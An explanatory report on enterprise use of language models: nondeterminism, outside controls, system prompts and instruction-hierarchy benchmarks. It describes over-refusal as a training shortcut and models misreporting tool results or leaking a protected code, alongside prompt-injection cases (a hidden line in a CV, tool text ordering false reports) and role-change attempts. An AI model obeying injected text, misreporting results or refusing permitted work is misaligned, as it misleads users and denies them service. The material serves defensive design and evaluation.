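# Large language models as black boxes in enterprise IT: sandboxing, outside controls and the limits of system prompts

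## Why IT architects treat a language model as a black box

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which produces a file of numbers, often billions, called weights. To produce an answer, software uses the weights and the input text to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. Companies build these models into help desks, document checkers and programming tools. The architects responsible for those systems often treat the model as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs, because they cannot interpret its inner workings or use them to predict what it will do.

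When conventional business software calculates interest incorrectly, a programmer can usually find the line of code that caused the error, but there is no such line when a language model approves the wrong refund. The usual remedy is to reword the model's instructions and try again, which shows only how the model responds to the new wording in the cases tested.

### What surrounds the model

The model keeps no memory between requests. Sathiesh Veera, an architect at the telecoms company AT&T, explained in an August 2026 interview with the podcast Software Engineering Radio that the application therefore has to supply all the context. The context window is everything the model reads to produce one output. Applications sort that text by role: the system prompt holds the operator's instructions, user messages hold what the customer typed, and other slots hold the model's earlier replies and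 the results of other software. The roles are labels within one stretch of text. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the rest (the instruction hierarchy), but models learn this ranking only as a tendency.

In Veera's example, a customer asks when they last made a payment and how much it was. The application sends the model the system prompt, the question and a description of the databases and services available. The model returns a tool call, a structured request, here to query the payments table. The model does not access the database itself. Ordinary code receives the request and can refuse it, for instance if the query asks for every column when only two are needed. If the request passes, the code checks that the application's account may read the table, runs the query, strips card details from the result and sends the rest back to the model, which writes the reply.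 Engineers use the term "agent" for a model in a loop like this, where it can request actions and react to their results.

The application also supplies the model with documents by searching an index for passages close in meaning to the question and pasting them into the context window. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures*, a vendor's guide, notes that tool calls let the model choose when to search. Without them, the application has to search for every message.

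Every action the model takes passes through ordinary code, where a programmer can add a check. All its input arrives as text in the same window, including text written by strangers. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text in the input makes the model follow instructions that neither the operator nor the user authorised. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV that sways the software scoring it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older attack in which a web visitor types database commands into a form. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never executes the visitor's text. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved, because a language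 model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data and uses both only to predict the next token.

### Four senses of "black box"

People who call a model a black box can mean several things, and the differences decide which remedies help.

In the most basic sense, a language model is a black box because its weights are numbers, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "refunds over £100 need a manager". An engineer with the complete file still could not check a company policy against it. *Secure LLM Usage* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026), a design pattern for security architects, contrasts language models with conventional applications, which apply fixed logic to structured inputs and produce predictable outputs. A language model takes in free text that nobody can formally validate, and the caller cannot follow the process that turns it into an answer.

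The model is also a black box in a commercial sense, because most firms rent it from a supplier and reach it over the internet. They never receive the weights or see the machines and software that run it.

A language model can also give different outputs for the same input. Part of this variation is deliberate. The software picks each token at random, favouring likelier tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). At temperature zero the software should always pick the likeliest token and the output should repeat exactly, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and servers change the order according to how many customers' requests they are processing together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism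 in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this dependence on server load as the main cause. The company asked an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each token depends on those before it, so one such difference can change the rest of an answer.

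*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the rounding had negligible effects for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant effects for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If these mid-range probabilities tend to occur in borderline cases, the model's answers will be least consistent in those cases, which is awkward for a business that wants to treat similar customers alike.

Finally, the supplier can change the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may release a new version under an old name without notice, so the model running in June may not be the one that passed its tests in March.

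### How much one input's outputs vary

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models, each through two interfaces. The models had to decide whether a medical device's documents met a stated requirement and answer Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine. Each of the fourteen combinations of model and interface received 70 requests, each sent five times a day for two days in byte-identical form. All fourteen varied in some part of their output, and twelve changed the label on at least one request.

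On the first day, GPT-6 Astra changed its label on 6 of the 70 requests through OpenAI's own interface, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 through Anthropic's. The highest count for any combination was 18. For one requirement about the number of glucose meters in a study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered Satisfied once, Not satisfied once and Cannot determine three times. It changed the passages it cited even more often than its labels, on 23 requests. Customers could not simply switch this variation off, because eight of the fourteen combinations rejected a temperature of zero and Google's four, according to its documentation, accept the setting but ignore it.

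These results call for caution because Suzuki works for a company that built a rival system designed to give identical outputs, and nobody outside the company has reproduced that system's results. The commercial figures cover only two days and one region, and they measure whether answers repeat, not whether they are correct. Still, other work has found a similar pattern. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), two OpenAI models each graded the same 23 students' assignments five times. GPT-4.1, which could run at temperature zero, gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which could not, did so for 13.0%, and its totals for a single student differed by as much as 5 points.

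Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked two models 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each. They compared the answers by meaning, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high even though the scores are rescaled and 0.93 corresponds to a raw score of 0.86.

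The two results are compatible, I.e. they measure different things.

Thirty explanations of bird flu can differ in wording but share nearly all their content. In a verdict, however, changing one word can trigger a payment, even if the average similarity between whole texts stays high. An architect can therefore tolerate variation in text that a person reads but should worry about it where software acts on the answer.

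### What changes on the firm's own machines

A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has the weights and decides when they change. The model is then no longer a black box in the commercial sense, and the supplier cannot change it without notice.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports that locally served models also drift between runs at temperature zero, for the same reasons of rounding and batching. A firm that serves its own model can reduce this drift. Suzuki served the open-weight Gemma 4 31B with software that keeps the order of additions fixed, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical. Without that protection, and with eight senders at once, the label changed on 5 of 70 requests. The protection made the concurrent run 18% longer; LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%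 for LMSYS's own serving software. The guarantee also depends on the hardware. When Suzuki moved the whole system to a different graphics processor, 34 of 776 labels changed.

Self-hosting a language model does not make its weights readable. Repeatability means that the same question gets the same answer, but that answer may be wrong, and the model may respond differently when the next customer phrases the question another way. A self-hosted model is also still vulnerable to prompt injection. Aurelius and Vitruvius therefore treat self-hosting as changing the risks that come from the supplier, but not those that come from the model.

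### An older engineering habit

Engineers worked with components they could not trust long before language models. An operating system limits which files and memory a program can reach, without first checking what the program is meant to do. Web developers assume that anything a browser sends may be hostile. In each case the designer gives the component a narrow interface, checks what passes through it, and grants only the access the task needs, a principle called least privilege.

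Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, adapt the habit to models. They let the model vary freely inside a bounded region, where its outputs count only as working drafts. A result takes effect only if it passes a check at the exit, whose conditions the designers fixed beforehand. The check covers the properties that later steps will use. If π(y) stands for those properties of a result y, two results y and y′ are equivalent whenever π(y) = π(y′). For a program written by a model, π might cover the program's behaviour under test, any new dependencies and the files the model altered, so two versions that match on these properties are interchangeable even if their code differs.

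The approach is sound for whatever the conditions can check. A rule can check that a refund is below a limit and belongs to a real order, but it is much harder to check that the customer deserved it. In Suzuki's study, "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" were equally well-formed answers. For such cases, Mandl and colleagues allow human approval as an exit condition.

### Likelihood and damage

Risk is roughly the likelihood of a failure times the damage it can do, and a safeguard can reduce either one. Suppose a hypothetical refund assistant handles 10,000 requests a month and wrongly grants one in a thousand, at an average of £200. The expected loss is 10 × £200, or £2,000 a month. A better system prompt or a better-trained model might halve the error rate, and so reduce the loss to £1,000. If the payment service instead refuses any refund above £50 without a manager's approval, whatever the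 model outputs, the ten errors can cost at most £500.

The gap widens when someone attacks the system. The rate of one in a thousand applies to ordinary customers. An attacker who finds wording that works will use it every time, so the likelihood for that attacker's requests is close to one. The £50 limit still holds, and a limit on refunds per order caps the total. For similar reasons, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model's input has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to focus on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

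The division of labour is imperfect. A guardrail that screens incoming text is an outside control, but it mostly makes harm less likely rather than limiting the damage. A cap limits damage only from the actions it covers, so the refund limit does nothing about a false promise in the chat window.

### The price of the wrapper

Extra checks take time and computing power, approvals take staff, and restrictions that limit the harm a model can do may also limit its usefulness. David C endorses a rule from a social media discussion that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. A model reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools one would give that stranger. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted in its report on his post that the person who proposed the rule had conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

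The objection is strongest against applying every check to every application. Architects can instead match the checks to what the system is allowed to do. Veera would skip some filters for an assistant that answers from public help pages and send payment questions to a separate agent with tighter access. Mandl and colleagues use the same criterion. A draft that nobody has acted on may not need a check after each model call, but an irreversible action needs one before it happens. Aurelius and Vitruvius also scale verification to the stakes, but they admit that people cannot realistically review model output at high volume, so a firm cannot rely on human approval for everything it finds hard to automate.

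Matching the wrapper of outside controls to the system depends on someone keeping an accurate list of what the system can reach, and that list tends to grow. An assistant that starts with help pages needs a different wrapper once it gains access to customer accounts, even if its model and system prompt have not changed. For some uses, no affordable wrapper will bring the remaining risk low enough, and David C advises that a language model may then be the wrong component.

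## How a system prompt acts on a model

If a help desk's operator adds "Only respond in English" to the system prompt, the instruction becomes part of the text in the model's context window. It can affect a reply only by changing the probabilities the model calculates for each next token. Adding it does not make any software check the language of the replies. Whether the model replies in English depends on how strongly the instruction influences those probabilities relative to the rest of the text, which depends on how the developers trained the model.

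### From the operator's text to the next token

In the context window, special tokens mark which parts are system messages, user messages, model outputs and tool results. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, describes this format and argues that the models of the time often gave a system prompt no more priority than text from a stranger, even though the markers distinguished the two. This can happen because a marker is just another token, and it affects the reply only through what the model learned about it in training.

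The model combines the sequence through attention heads, small calculating units of which even a modest model has about a thousand. To help predict the next token, a head gives every position t in the text a score s(t), and converts the scores into weights:

α(t) = exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(u)), where the sum runs over all positions u.

The head's output is the weighted sum Σ α(t)v(t), where v(t) is a list of numbers that carries information from position t. The weights always add up to 1, so more weight on the operator's system prompt leaves less for the user's message. In a toy case with two positions, one from the system prompt with a score of 2 and one from the user's message with a score of 3, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If further training raises the system prompt's score to 4, the weights swap, but no score, however high, brings the user's weight to exactly zero.

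Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, studied this competition inside open-weight models. In one failing case, where the reply opened with the French word "Je", attention was concentrated on the user's conflicting instruction, especially in the later layers. In the heads that favoured the user's instruction, they then scaled up the numbers v(t) for the system prompt and scaled down those for the user's text. On tests with directly conflicting instructions, this raised the share of replies that followed the system prompt from under 18% to as much as 92%.

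The intervention is better evidence than the attention pattern, because changing the balance between the two texts also changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers put two conflicting instructions in the user's message, attributed one to a higher authority and scaled that one down, the models also followed it less. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, well short of the strongest commercial systems. The technique needs access to a model's internals, so it can't be used on rented models.

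Even if a model knew who wrote each message, it would still have to work out which parts are instructions. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an email asking when a company will release its next product. The question is information to report if the user has asked for a summary of new emails, but a request if the user has asked the model to reply to them. Answering that request may break a rule in the system prompt against sharing project details. Software that saw only the email could not tell which case applied, so the model has to decide.

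### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues tried to train the model to follow the ranking. They divided lower-ranked instructions into those that fit the system prompt and those that don't. For example, if the system prompt sets up a car sales assistant, the model should reply in Spanish when a customer asks it to, but it should not change roles when a customer says it is now a gardening helper.

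For instructions that fit, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, spread the pieces across the system prompt and the user's message, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For instructions that don't fit, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen them, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore, which is cautious but, as the email example shows, crude.

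"The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system prompts priority over user messages, and user messages priority over tool outputs. Compared with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples, the model's resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. The paper also tested a system prompt that spelled out the ranking and told the model to disregard anything that contradicted it. The trained model did far better than the comparison model with this prompt, though adding the prompt to the trained model sometimes helped a little more. An operator who writes "these rules override all others" is therefore relying mostly on training that the supplier may or may not have done.

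Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, give the ranking a more exact form. It now has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. (OpenAI reserves the system level for itself and gives the firm that builds an application the developer level, so the "system prompt" of this report is often a developer message there.) Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that role i would accept. Going down from the highest role:

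Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

If the operator requires English and the user wants fewer than 50 words, the model should give a reply that satisfies both. If the user wants French, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's instruction. A program that could compute which replies satisfy each instruction would never let a user override an operator, but the model learns to imitate the outcome from examples instead of computing those replies.

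Each training exercise contains a high-ranking instruction that is easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether the reply complied. A second model writes a conflicting lower-ranked message and revises it several times, based on how the model in training responds, to make it harder to resist. The model in training then produces several replies to the final version. The program scores them, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make replies like the successful ones more likely. Simple checks matter because a model can learn to exploit a vague or faulty check instead of learning the task.

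By OpenAI's own measurements, the training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. On one public test, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.91 for conflicts between developer and user but stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. When the researchers trained another model to attack the improved version, the attacking model's success rate started low and then rose.

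Wallace and colleagues compare the hierarchy to an operating system's levels of privilege. The comparison describes the aim well, but an operating system blocks requests that lack permission, and hierarchy training adds no step that could block a violation. The model still calculates the next token in the same way, only with different weights. The training can make violations very unlikely in the kinds of conflict it covered and, if it generalises, in others.

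### The shortcut of refusing too much

A model being trained to protect a password can get a perfect score by refusing every message that mentions passwords. It then scores well on resistance to attack but can't help a customer who has forgotten their password. Wallace and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. Their model followed harmless instructions almost as well as the comparison model on most tests, but did worse on harmless questions about its system prompt and requests that resembled attacks.

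To keep the model from learning refusal as a shortcut, Guo and colleagues added training exercises in which refusal counts as failure. For example, the system prompt might give a password and state that it isn't confidential, and the model has to reveal it even when the request looks suspicious. They also trained a version without these exercises. Its average resistance was slightly higher (0.957 against 0.941), but it scored lower on tests that penalise needless refusal (0.831 against 0.950) and on helpfulness in safety-related conversations (0.613 against 0.773). A buyer who compared only the resistance figures would therefore pick the worse model.

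The full training also had drawbacks. GPT-5-Mini's replies beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 71% of the time before the training and 66% after, and a measure of how well users like the style of the answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed.

### Three places where a reasoning model fails

Reasoning models write out intermediate working, a trace, before they reply. Kariyappa and Suh, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used these traces to find out where a broken rule goes wrong. They assign each failure to the first of three stages that breaks:

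- **Identification:** the trace omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** the trace contains the relevant instructions but ranks them wrongly or misses the conflict between them.
- **Realisation:** the trace reaches the right conclusion and the reply breaks the rule anyway.

One study tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conversations in which the user's last message contradicted the system prompt. That message came either right after the system prompt or after four or eight harmless exchanges. Each conversation length was tested with 541 conflicts over checkable rules, such as letter case or the number of bullet points, and 1,860 over safety rules, such as not revealing a protected phrase.

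No single stage explains most failures for every model and type of rule. On the checkable rules, Qwen mostly failed at resolution when the two instructions were close together, and increasingly at identification as the conversation grew. Gemma's failures also shifted towards identification, though it failed less often overall. On the safety rules, Gemma rarely failed at any conversation length, Qwen failed mainly at resolution, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at realisation. In one realisation failure, the model wrote in its trace that the reply must not contain a secret access code, then included the code in the reply.

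A smaller test on Gemma used almost the same rule as the one at the start of this section. The system prompt required English, and the user's last message asked for French. With one harmless exchange between the two, Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. Yet when asked whether the user's message conflicted with a higher instruction, Gemma answered correctly almost every time, so it could still detect the rule even when the rule no longer influenced its reply.

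These diagnoses depend on the traces, which Kariyappa and Suh treat as evidence about the model's processing and not a complete record of it. They also depend on another language model, which did the sorting. Still, the distinction matters when rewording a prompt. Moving or repeating a rule might help a model that overlooks it, but new wording seems less likely to help a model whose trace already states the rule and applies it correctly.

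### Willingness to refuse and skill at telling requests apart

Many operators also use the system prompt to make a model refuse harmful requests. An increase in refusals of such requests doesn't by itself show that a stricter prompt has worked, because a model that had started refusing everything would show the same increase. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) use signal detection theory to measure a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones separately from its general tendency to refuse.

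Let H be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and FA the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability rises when the model refuses more unsafe requests without refusing more safe ones. The criterion measures how readily the model refuses, and a lower value means it refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe.

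In the experiment, thirteen models answered the same requests under each of 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, each at three levels of explicitness and in three wordings. Gupta and Tanwisuth report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the proportion of variation a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. The prompt's priority had an effect size of .286 for willingness to refuse and .080 for discriminability. The choice of model had an effect size of .914 for discriminability.

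More explicit wording did not help the models tell requests apart either. Average d′ was 2.36 with vague prompts, 2.35 with explicit prompts and 2.41 with explicit prompts that included a fallback for uncertain cases, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The average criterion fell across the same three prompt types, from .506 to .435 to .363.

The effect of such a shift can be calculated by rearranging the formulas to z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. The average criterion was .553 under prompts that put answering first and .302 under prompts that put refusing first. The first two rows below apply those values to a model with a d′ of 2.4. The third keeps the answer-first criterion but uses a better model, with a d′ of 3.0, about the level the study found for Gemma-4-31B. The percentages come from the formulas, and the study does not report them.

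| Case | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first prompt | 2.4 | .553 | 74% | 4.0% |
| Refuse-first prompt | 2.4 | .302 | 82% | 6.7% |
| Answer-first prompt, better model | 3.0 | .553 | 83% | 2.0% |

The stricter, refuse-first prompt produces more correct refusals but also more wrongful ones, while the better model produces slightly more correct refusals and half as many wrongful ones. How useful the prompt is depends on the traffic. In 10,000 requests of which 100 are unsafe, it would stop about 7 more unsafe requests and turn away about 265 more safe ones. It would probably turn away fewer safe requests in real traffic, because the safe requests in the study were ones that sound dangerous, but most services do receive far more safe requests than unsafe ones. The prompt may still be worth using if a single harmful answer would do enough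 damage.

These results have several limitations. The ten open-weight models answered 850 requests under each system prompt, but the three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30. Only eight of the 28 requests common to all 13 models were unsafe, so one changed answer moves a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests by 12.5 percentage points. The main pattern still holds for the ten open-weight models alone. A small language model labelled the replies without seeing the requests, and a human who checked 105 replies from the commercial models agreed with the final labels on 72 of them. The system prompts were also a sentence or two long and set a single priority, unlike those most businesses write.

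That last point may explain why Guo and colleagues got a better result. They put a safety policy written for each type of harmful request into GPT-5-Mini's system prompt. After hierarchy training, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7% without a loss of helpfulness, which suggests that the model got better at recognizing harmful requests rather than just refusing more often. The policy was more specific than Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts, and the model had just been trained to follow such policies. A detailed policy may therefore work better on a model trained to use it, although the evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own model.

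### What a system prompt governs well

A system prompt works best when nobody has much reason to contradict it. It can give the assistant a role and a tone, set the format of its answers, limit it to a subject and provide defaults for when the user hasn't said what to do. Kariyappa and Suh retested their checkable rules with final messages that fitted the system prompt. After eight intervening exchanges, Gemma's replies passed the checks 96% of the time, whereas at the same length it never kept to English once the user asked for French.

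Writing a preference as a default can prevent a conflict between the system prompt and the user's message. "Reply in English unless the customer writes in another language" covers a message in French. Under "Only respond in English", the same message conflicts with the instruction, and the model may reply in French anyway. An operator who doesn't mind which language the customer gets has no reason to use the stricter instruction.

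Prompts can also change what kind of reply a model gives, though the effect in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment was modest. Models asked a clarifying question in 47.4% of replies when the system prompt put clarification first, compared with 32.3% under the other priorities. Prompts that favoured safe alternatives to a harmful request raised the share of replies offering one from 2.8% to 6.8%. These figures aren't compliance rates, because not every request in the test needed a question or an alternative.

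A long, detailed prompt can do more. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that models pick up from accidental patterns in their training data. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, said no and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Other models refused harmless requests or wrote code that nobody had asked for. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, repeated their search for such faults in Claude models using Anthropic's published system prompts, which describe the intended behaviour at length. The faults became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but in the paper's words the prompts "do not solve these issues".

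The instructions may not be the only cause of the improvement. Murray and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model that had learned to deny true claims about inventors, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. Placing other exchanges before the question made the denials less common, even when those exchanges were examples of the same fault. The extra text may have helped by making the input look less like the short questions from which the model had learned the habit. An operator who adds a rule and sees a fault disappear could check for this by replacing the rule with an unrelated passage of the same length. If the fault does not return, the model may not have been following the rule.

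## How often system prompt rules hold when other text contradicts them

In early 2025, leading language models usually broke a system prompt's rule when the user asked for the opposite. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. They put one rule in the system prompt, such as to write at least ten sentences, and a contradictory one in the user's message, such as to write fewer than five. A program checked which rule each reply met. Replies that met neither, perhaps because they mixed two languages, counted as failures.

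When given a single rule and no contradiction, the models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. With the contradiction, each model's average compliance rate was between 9.6% and 45.8%. The best result, 63.8%, came from GPT-4o on short, simple instructions, after the researchers added a sentence telling the model to always follow the system prompt's rule. With longer instructions and the same added sentence, GPT-4o followed the rule 40.7% of the time.

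Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used rules closer to those a business would write. They adapted 14 system prompts from public collections of custom assistants and wrote 239 user messages by hand, some compatible with the prompt and some conflicting with it. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of these cases and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, passed 83.3%. On 504 further cases, which included unrelated material that could distract the model, the scores were 54.6% and 81.5%. But DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, passed only 46.9% of the handwritten cases.

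By mid-2026 the best models kept nearly all the rules in a much larger test, although the average model still broke many of them.

### How IH-Benchmark counts a pass

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in *IH-BENCHMARK*, released in July. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so GPT 5.4 appears three times. All three authors work for HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems and so has an interest in demonstrating weaknesses in models.

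The benchmark has 2,323 scenarios that contain a conflict. In 499 of them, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the other 1,824, the user makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of the latest emails, and a tool returns text containing an instruction nobody authorised. These test whether the model ranks the user above the tool, so the rule being tested is often the user's request rather than a line in the system prompt. Some of these scenarios run inside simulated agents for coding, retail and health support, where the model chooses which tools to call and a simulated purchase or closed ticket stays in place for the rest of the scenario.

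Each scenario has a condition that the reply must meet. For most scenarios, a small program can check the condition by looking for a forbidden word, identifying the language or reading the arguments of a tool call. For 1,103 of the benchmark's 2,688 scenarios, the condition also involves a judgement that a program cannot make, such as whether the reply strayed into a banned topic. In those cases, a second language model, GPT 5.6 Terra, grades the reply on a four-level scale, and the software converts the grade to pass or fail. The researchers compared the model's decisions with human labels on 300 replies and found no disagreements.

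To pass, a model must follow the rule under test, but it does not have to finish the user's task. A refusal can therefore pass when the rule is a prohibition, but not when the rule requires an action. Empty replies always fail. Because this scoring could overrate a model that refuses everything, the researchers examined 10,000 passing replies from the tool scenarios. The model had fully completed the original task in 79.0% of them, substantially completed it in another 16.8%, and not attempted it in just under 1%.

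The remaining 365 scenarios are controls without a conflict. On average, the models passed 96.6% of the controls with a system prompt rule and 98.3% of those with tool results, which suggests that most failures in the other scenarios came from the conflict rather than an inability to do the task.

McCauley and colleagues ran every scenario five times for each configuration. They averaged the results in stages, giving equal weight to each type of rule within a category, to each category, and to user conflicts and tool conflicts. The 1,824 tool scenarios therefore count as much in total as the 499 user scenarios, and an overall score is not the share of all scenarios passed. The largest standard deviation in overall score between runs of any configuration was 2.5 percentage points, far smaller than the differences between the strongest and weakest models.

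### Conflicts with users and conflicts with tool results

Mean compliance was 84.6% when users contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when tool results contradicted the user. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B-A22B to 97.8% for GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning.

| Configuration | User contradicts system prompt | Tool result contradicts user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
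| GPT 5.4, no reasoning | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 92.3% | 77.7% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored similarly when the conflicting text came from users, but nearly 39 points apart when it came from emails or web pages that the application read. Models that did well on one kind of conflict tended to do well on the other (the correlation was 0.83), but the exceptions are large enough that a firm should test the kind its application will encounter.

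The reasoning setting also matters, and the operator often controls it. Turning reasoning on raised GPT 5.4's score by about 4 points when user messages contradicted the system prompt and by about 16 when tool results did. Gemma 4 31B gained about 3 and 15 points. Reasoning makes each request slower and more expensive, but a firm that turns it off may lose much of the model's resistance to injected text.

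Models available only through their suppliers averaged 88.7% and 79.3% on the two kinds of conflict, against 78.6% and 55.5% for open-weight models. But with reasoning on, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored higher than several commercial models, so a firm that wants to run a model on its own machines can do better than the open-weight average.

### Which rules hold

The averages combine rules that nearly every model keeps with rules that many models break about half the time. These are mean compliance rates across the 32 configurations when a user contradicted the system prompt:

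| Rule in the system prompt | Mean compliance |
|---|---|
| Discuss only the permitted topic | 97.1% |
| Make no negative claims about the company's brand | 96.4% |
| Do not call one named tool | 89.5% |
| Call no tool except one named tool | 70.4% |
| Leave out no required detail when reporting a record | 68.7% |
| Call no tools at all | 53.2% |

The first two rows support the view that a system prompt is good at setting an assistant's subject and attitude. The last row counts against relying on a prompt to keep a model from using tools. A complete ban is also one of the simplest rules to enforce in ordinary code, since the application can decline every tool call. GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning scored 100% across all the rules on which tools it could call, so the difficulty isn't inherent in language models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 35.8% on the same group.

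Models followed rules about how to use a permitted tool more often than rules about whether to use one. They kept to the authorised arguments and targets 91.5% of the time, but obeyed bans on tools 71.0% of the time. This evidence suggests that a rule that a model may look up only this customer's record is more dependable than a rule that it may look up nothing. Even the more dependable kind of rule failed in about one of every twelve attempts to get round it.

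Text returned by tools affected a different set of rules. The models usually resisted instructions in that text to take a harmful action. They refrained from closing other people's support tickets in 94.0% of cases and from leaking another ticket's details in 86.8%. They were much more likely to follow instructions to change their answers. Models kept to the user's language in only 45.9% of cases when told to reply in another, and accurately reported what the tool had returned in 45.4% of cases when told to misreport it.

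A false report of an invoice or an appointment is more dangerous than a reply in the wrong language, which the user will notice. The false report may look normal, and a person may act on it, so even an application that cannot pay or delete anything can do damage this way. The strongest models mostly avoided the problem (Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in every category of tool conflict), but others were uneven. GLM 5 scored 91.8% on unauthorised actions and 56.8% on faithful reporting.

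McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that suppliers may have trained their models specifically against harmful actions, which could have influenced the agent results. If so, a high score on those scenarios reflects safety training as well as the instruction hierarchy, and models may not do as well when a business forbids an action that looks harmless.

### What firmer wording achieves

McCauley and colleagues wrote many of the system prompt rules at three levels of firmness. The first level only stated the rule. The second also forbade workarounds and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third added a scripted refusal for direct requests to break it.

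On 99 scenarios that existed at all three levels, mean compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% with the strengthening clauses and was 85.0% with the scripted refusal. The third score isn't directly comparable with the other two, because at that level a reply passed only if it kept the original rule and also gave the prescribed refusal. A model that protected a customer's address but declined in its own words would fail. At least 85.0% of replies therefore kept the original rule, but the true share could be higher than 93.2%, so it is unclear whether the third version weakened the rule.

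Adding the scripted refusal lowered DeepSeek V3.1 from 88.6% to 41.1% but raised Qwen 3 235B-A22B from 70.6% to 82.0%. An operator whose lawyers want exact wording should therefore treat the script as a second rule and test it separately.

Strengthening clauses raised the lowest scores most. Qwen 3 235B-A22B rose from 33.1% to 70.6%, and GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning from 98.4% to 100%. Anthropic likewise reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product improved the handling of harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that stricter prompts mainly made models more likely to refuse, so anyone who strengthens a prompt should also retest harmless requests.

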